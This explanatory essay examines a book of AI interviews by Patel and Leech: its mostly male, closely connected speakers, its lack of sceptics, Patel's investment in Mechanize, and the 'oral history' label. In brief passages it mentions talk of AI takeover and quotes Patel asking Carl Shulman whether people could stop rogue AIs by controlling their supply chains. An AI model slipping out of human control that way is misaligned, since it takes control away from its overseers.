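The reader who disputed the Google figure also complained on Goodreads that Patel was biased towards hype, citing a place where one sentence of pessimism came before pages on how AI might develop. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on whom Patel and Leech included. In the Wall Street Journal, Matthew Hutson counted 20 people, 19 of them men. The publisher, Patel and Leech, and reviewers have named at least 15.

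| Group | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Company heads | Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Mark Zuckerberg of Meta |
| Laboratory researchers | Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of Anthropic; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI; John Schulman, another OpenAI co-founder, who led the creation of ChatGPT; Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, researchers at Anthropic; François Chollet, then at Google, who created the programming library Keras |
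| Safety thinkers and forecasters | Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the research institute MIRI; Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy; Carl Shulman, an adviser there; Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who forecasts AGI by 2027 |
| Outside scholars and writers | Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University; Gwern Branwen, an essayist |

Cotra must be the one woman. The speakers are more closely connected than the table shows. Amodei, Kaplan, Douglas and Bricken all worked at Anthropic when the book came out. According to American Affairs, all seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, so at least five of the fifteen speakers had worked there at some point. One Goodreads reader was surprised by how often people from Open Philanthropy appeared compared with research scientists.

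American Affairs also lists Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, but he is probably not in the book. Patel released his interview with Nadella after the cutoff. Stripe Press also names five well-known interviewees in its description, including Zuckerberg, and would very likely have named Nadella if he were in the book.

### The two new interviews

Sources differ on which two interviews had not appeared before. Leech's note on Goodreads names Cotra and John Schulman, but the publisher names Cotra and Kaplan, and Patel also named Kaplan at the launch. The podcast directory Chartable lists an episode with Schulman from 15 May 2024, so unless Patel interviewed him a second time, Leech was mistaken and the new interviews are with Cotra and Kaplan.

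Without Cotra's interview, the book would have had no women in it. Patel and Leech could go beyond the episodes already released, but they used both new interviews for people who took the prospect of very powerful AI seriously, when they could have used one for a critic.

### How Patel chooses guests

At the launch, Patel said he chooses guests mainly by whether he would enjoy the week or two of reading and research he does for each interview. He does not try to find a representative sample of the field. Influential people often ask to come on the show, and he usually turns them down. He said that famous guests do little for the podcast's growth. His most popular guest is the historian Sarah Paine, followed by David Reich, a geneticist who studies ancient DNA, and then Nadella and Zuckerberg. Patel thought Douglas, Bricken and Aschenbrenner probably ranked above the heads of the AI labs.

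This test favours people who have written a lot, which helps explain why Branwen appears alongside chief executives. It also favours people Patel already finds interesting, and his friends influence that. He told Douglas and Bricken that the podcast's output came from them and a couple of other people "feeding me ideas", in a group chat and in person. He was probably being modest, but it means that some of the people answering questions in the book had also helped to shape those questions.

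American Affairs describes the San Francisco AI scene as small. Many of its members attended the same university programmes, worked at the same companies or met at the same house parties. Cowen comes from an older circle, the George Mason economists who were among Patel's first guests.

The same review credits Patel with winning his guests' trust by rarely raising the controversies a journalist would ask about. Another Goodreads reader found the speakers too cautious to say much and thought many were quietly marketing their work. The trust may have been more useful on some subjects than others, because a chief executive can speculate freely about why scaling works without giving away anything about the company's next model.

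### Is the book one-sided?

American Affairs points out that Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus are absent from the book. LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that LLMs are a dead end, and Marcus has built a career on arguing that scaling will hit fundamental limits. LeCun's absence is especially noticeable because Zuckerberg, who employed him at the time, is in the book.

Chollet is the main dissenter. He doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI, and he created a test called ARC-AGI to distinguish knowing a lot from being able to learn something new. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to another grid. Each puzzle has a different rule, so training on most of the internet shouldn't help much.

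OpenAI later scored highly on the test. In Pathways to Progress, Leech says the company reportedly spent about $3 million running a model on around 1,000 grids, or roughly $3,000 a grid. He uses the example to show how a company can buy a better score on a narrow test. People can do most of these puzzles in minutes, so such an expensive result did not settle the argument in OpenAI's favour.

Cowen has a different doubt, which Patel summarised at the launch. Cowen does not expect explosive economic growth because bottlenecks would limit the gains. If a drug takes ten years to develop, including six years of clinical trials, an AI that did everything else instantly would reduce the total to six years. A cleverer AI could reduce it further only by shortening the trials.

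Patel strongly disagrees with Cowen about how much AGI will raise economic growth. On Limitless, he said Cowen expects it to add about half a percentage point a year, whereas he himself expects growth in the tens of percent. If an economy normally grows by 2 percent a year, it would double in about 28 years with Cowen's increase, and in less than four years if it grew by 20 percent a year instead.

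American Affairs argues that if the interviews were merely hype, they would probably be more uniform. That argument is only partly convincing.

Much of the disagreement in the book is about what very powerful AI would do and whether people could control it. Yudkowsky and Zuckerberg can disagree completely about that and still both assume that such AI is coming. LeCun or Marcus would have challenged that assumption. This may be why one Goodreads reader complained in the same sentence about hype and about outlandish talk of AI takeover, since both involve claims that AI will be very powerful. Chollet and Cowen do question how powerful it will be, but American Affairs is broadly right to call the book "a community talking to itself".

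Leech has also described an aim beyond recording what people think. When a member of the Pathways to Progress reading group asked about AI companies' vague claims of enormous returns, he answered that the book was partly meant to encourage readers to believe most of what the companies say. He said the companies are trying to build a system that improves itself and can then solve nearly every other problem. But in the same conversation he said that the heads of AI labs have strong incentives, have been wrong before and must justify their claims like anyone else.

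These remarks are compatible if the first is about what the companies are trying to do and the second is about whether they will succeed. The book is good evidence on the first point, because the researchers discuss the details of AGI at such length that it is hard to think the whole idea is a sales pitch. But sincere people can be wrong about what they are able to build, and the book includes too few critics for readers to judge whether these researchers are wrong.

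Reviewers also disagree about how well the book covers policy. American Affairs found no debate about export controls or about whether federal law should override state AI laws, and a Goodreads reader found no real discussion of regulation. The saahityaedams review, however, praises a "very thorough discussion" of the implications for society and public policy, though from a Western perspective. The reviewers seem to be looking for different things, since the speakers do discuss what AI might do to governments and to relations between them. In a passage Arena quotes, for example, Patel asks Carl Shulman whether people could disrupt rogue AIs by controlling the supply chains those AIs would need at first. The speakers say much less about which laws a legislature should pass, although Patel has argued elsewhere for export controls on chips.

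After the book came out, Patel interviewed Richard Sutton and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose absence from the book another Goodreads reader had noticed. Both are more cautious about what scaling alone can achieve. American Affairs adds that neither is much of a sceptic by ordinary standards, since they still expect AI to become at least a trillion-dollar industry. Sutton's interview matters more for the book, because the book's appendix reprints his 2019 essay in favour of using more computation. According to a Norwegian reader on Goodreads, he challenges scaling as a path to AGI in the interview, so anyone who reads only the book will miss his doubts about LLMs.

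### Does Patel have a financial stake in AI?

American Affairs says that Patel has never worked for an AI lab, "freeing him from financial conflicts of interest". That does not follow, because people can have a financial stake in an industry without working in it.

In April 2025, about three weeks after the digital edition appeared, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced in *Mechanize, Inc* a start-up that aims to enable "the full automation of the economy". They planned to build simulated workplaces where AI models could learn ordinary jobs by trial and error, and tests of how well the models did. They list Patel as an investor, along with Sholto Douglas, one of his interviewees, and Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, which owns Patel's publisher.

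The founders did not give dates or amounts for these investments, and Patel may have made his after the book's cutoff. But the announcement came months before the hardcover came out and ten months before the review in American Affairs.

Patel has argued against the most optimistic AI forecasts, but this does not show that he is disinterested. On Limitless in July 2025, he disagreed with people who say AGI is two years away, partly because developers have no large collection of recordings of people using computers, from which models could learn to do office work. Mechanize was founded to fill much the same gap, and Patel cited one of its blog posts to explain the problem. He also compared AI companies' revenue of $10 billion with the $60 trillion that the world pays in wages each year, the figure Barnett and colleagues gave when describing their market. Mechanize does well if today's models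 are bad at ordinary work and later ones are good at it, which is roughly what Patel predicts. He may well have invested in the company because he already believed this.

The same three men later invested in Antithesis, a software-testing company, in a December 2025 funding round (Fortune, 2026). Antithesis is not an AI lab, so the investment mainly shows how closely they are connected. Stripe also sponsored the Branwen episode, and the podcast's archive lists Collison as a guest in February 2024. There is no sign that Stripe influenced who appeared in the book, and Leech's complaint about interference concerned definitions. Still, a company that publishes Patel and advertises on his show is unlikely to have pressed him for a more hostile book.

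More recently, the podcast has carried advertising from an AI lab. On the page for the August 2026 episode *Dylan Patel*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) names Grok Bot, a product of Elon Musk's xAI, as a sponsor and describes using it to look for a new editor. The sponsorship came too late to affect the book, but it is another reason not to describe him as free of financial conflicts.

### Is it an oral history?

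American Affairs contrasts the book with earlier oral histories. Studs Terkel interviewed steelworkers, Alessandro Portelli recorded the lives of coal miners, and the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency, collected the stories of formerly enslaved people. The idea was that official archives had missed something these people knew. Patel interviewed people at the centre of power instead.

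Oral history also has an older tradition of recording the powerful. Allan Nevins, who founded Columbia University's oral history office in 1948, mainly sought out prominent people, partly because the telephone was replacing the letters historians had relied on. A similar argument applies to AI. According to American Affairs, information in the field travels through conversations, private chats, shared documents and informal blogs. Future historians may have trouble finding much of it.

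The "oral history" label also fits less well because oral historians usually ask people what they did and saw, whereas Patel mostly asked how AI works and what will happen next. One Goodreads reader compared the book with the Internet History Podcast, whose interviews took place many years after the events. Patel's approach has the advantage that his guests could not adjust their predictions to fit the outcome, but it produces less history. Another reader wanted at least a brief account of how the main companies developed.

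Gwern Branwen's memory of reading the GPT-3 paper is one of the book's clearest first-hand accounts of the past, but his interview was unusual. He explains that it was designed mainly as text. He did not want to release audio or video of himself, so the public episode was a re-enactment.

Terkel might have interviewed some of the workers in the industry Leech describes in Pathways to Progress. Leech mentions companies worth billions of dollars that pay people, including experts in the Global South, to produce training data, and the small industry that builds large electrical transformers to order. None of the fifteen named speakers does either kind of work.

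On Goodreads, Leech calls the term "oral history" a "protective amulet" and "an admission of fragility and modesty". The term does protect the editors somewhat if the speakers turn out to be wrong about AI, since the editors were only recording their opinions. It protects them less from complaints about who is missing, because Patel and Leech chose the speakers.
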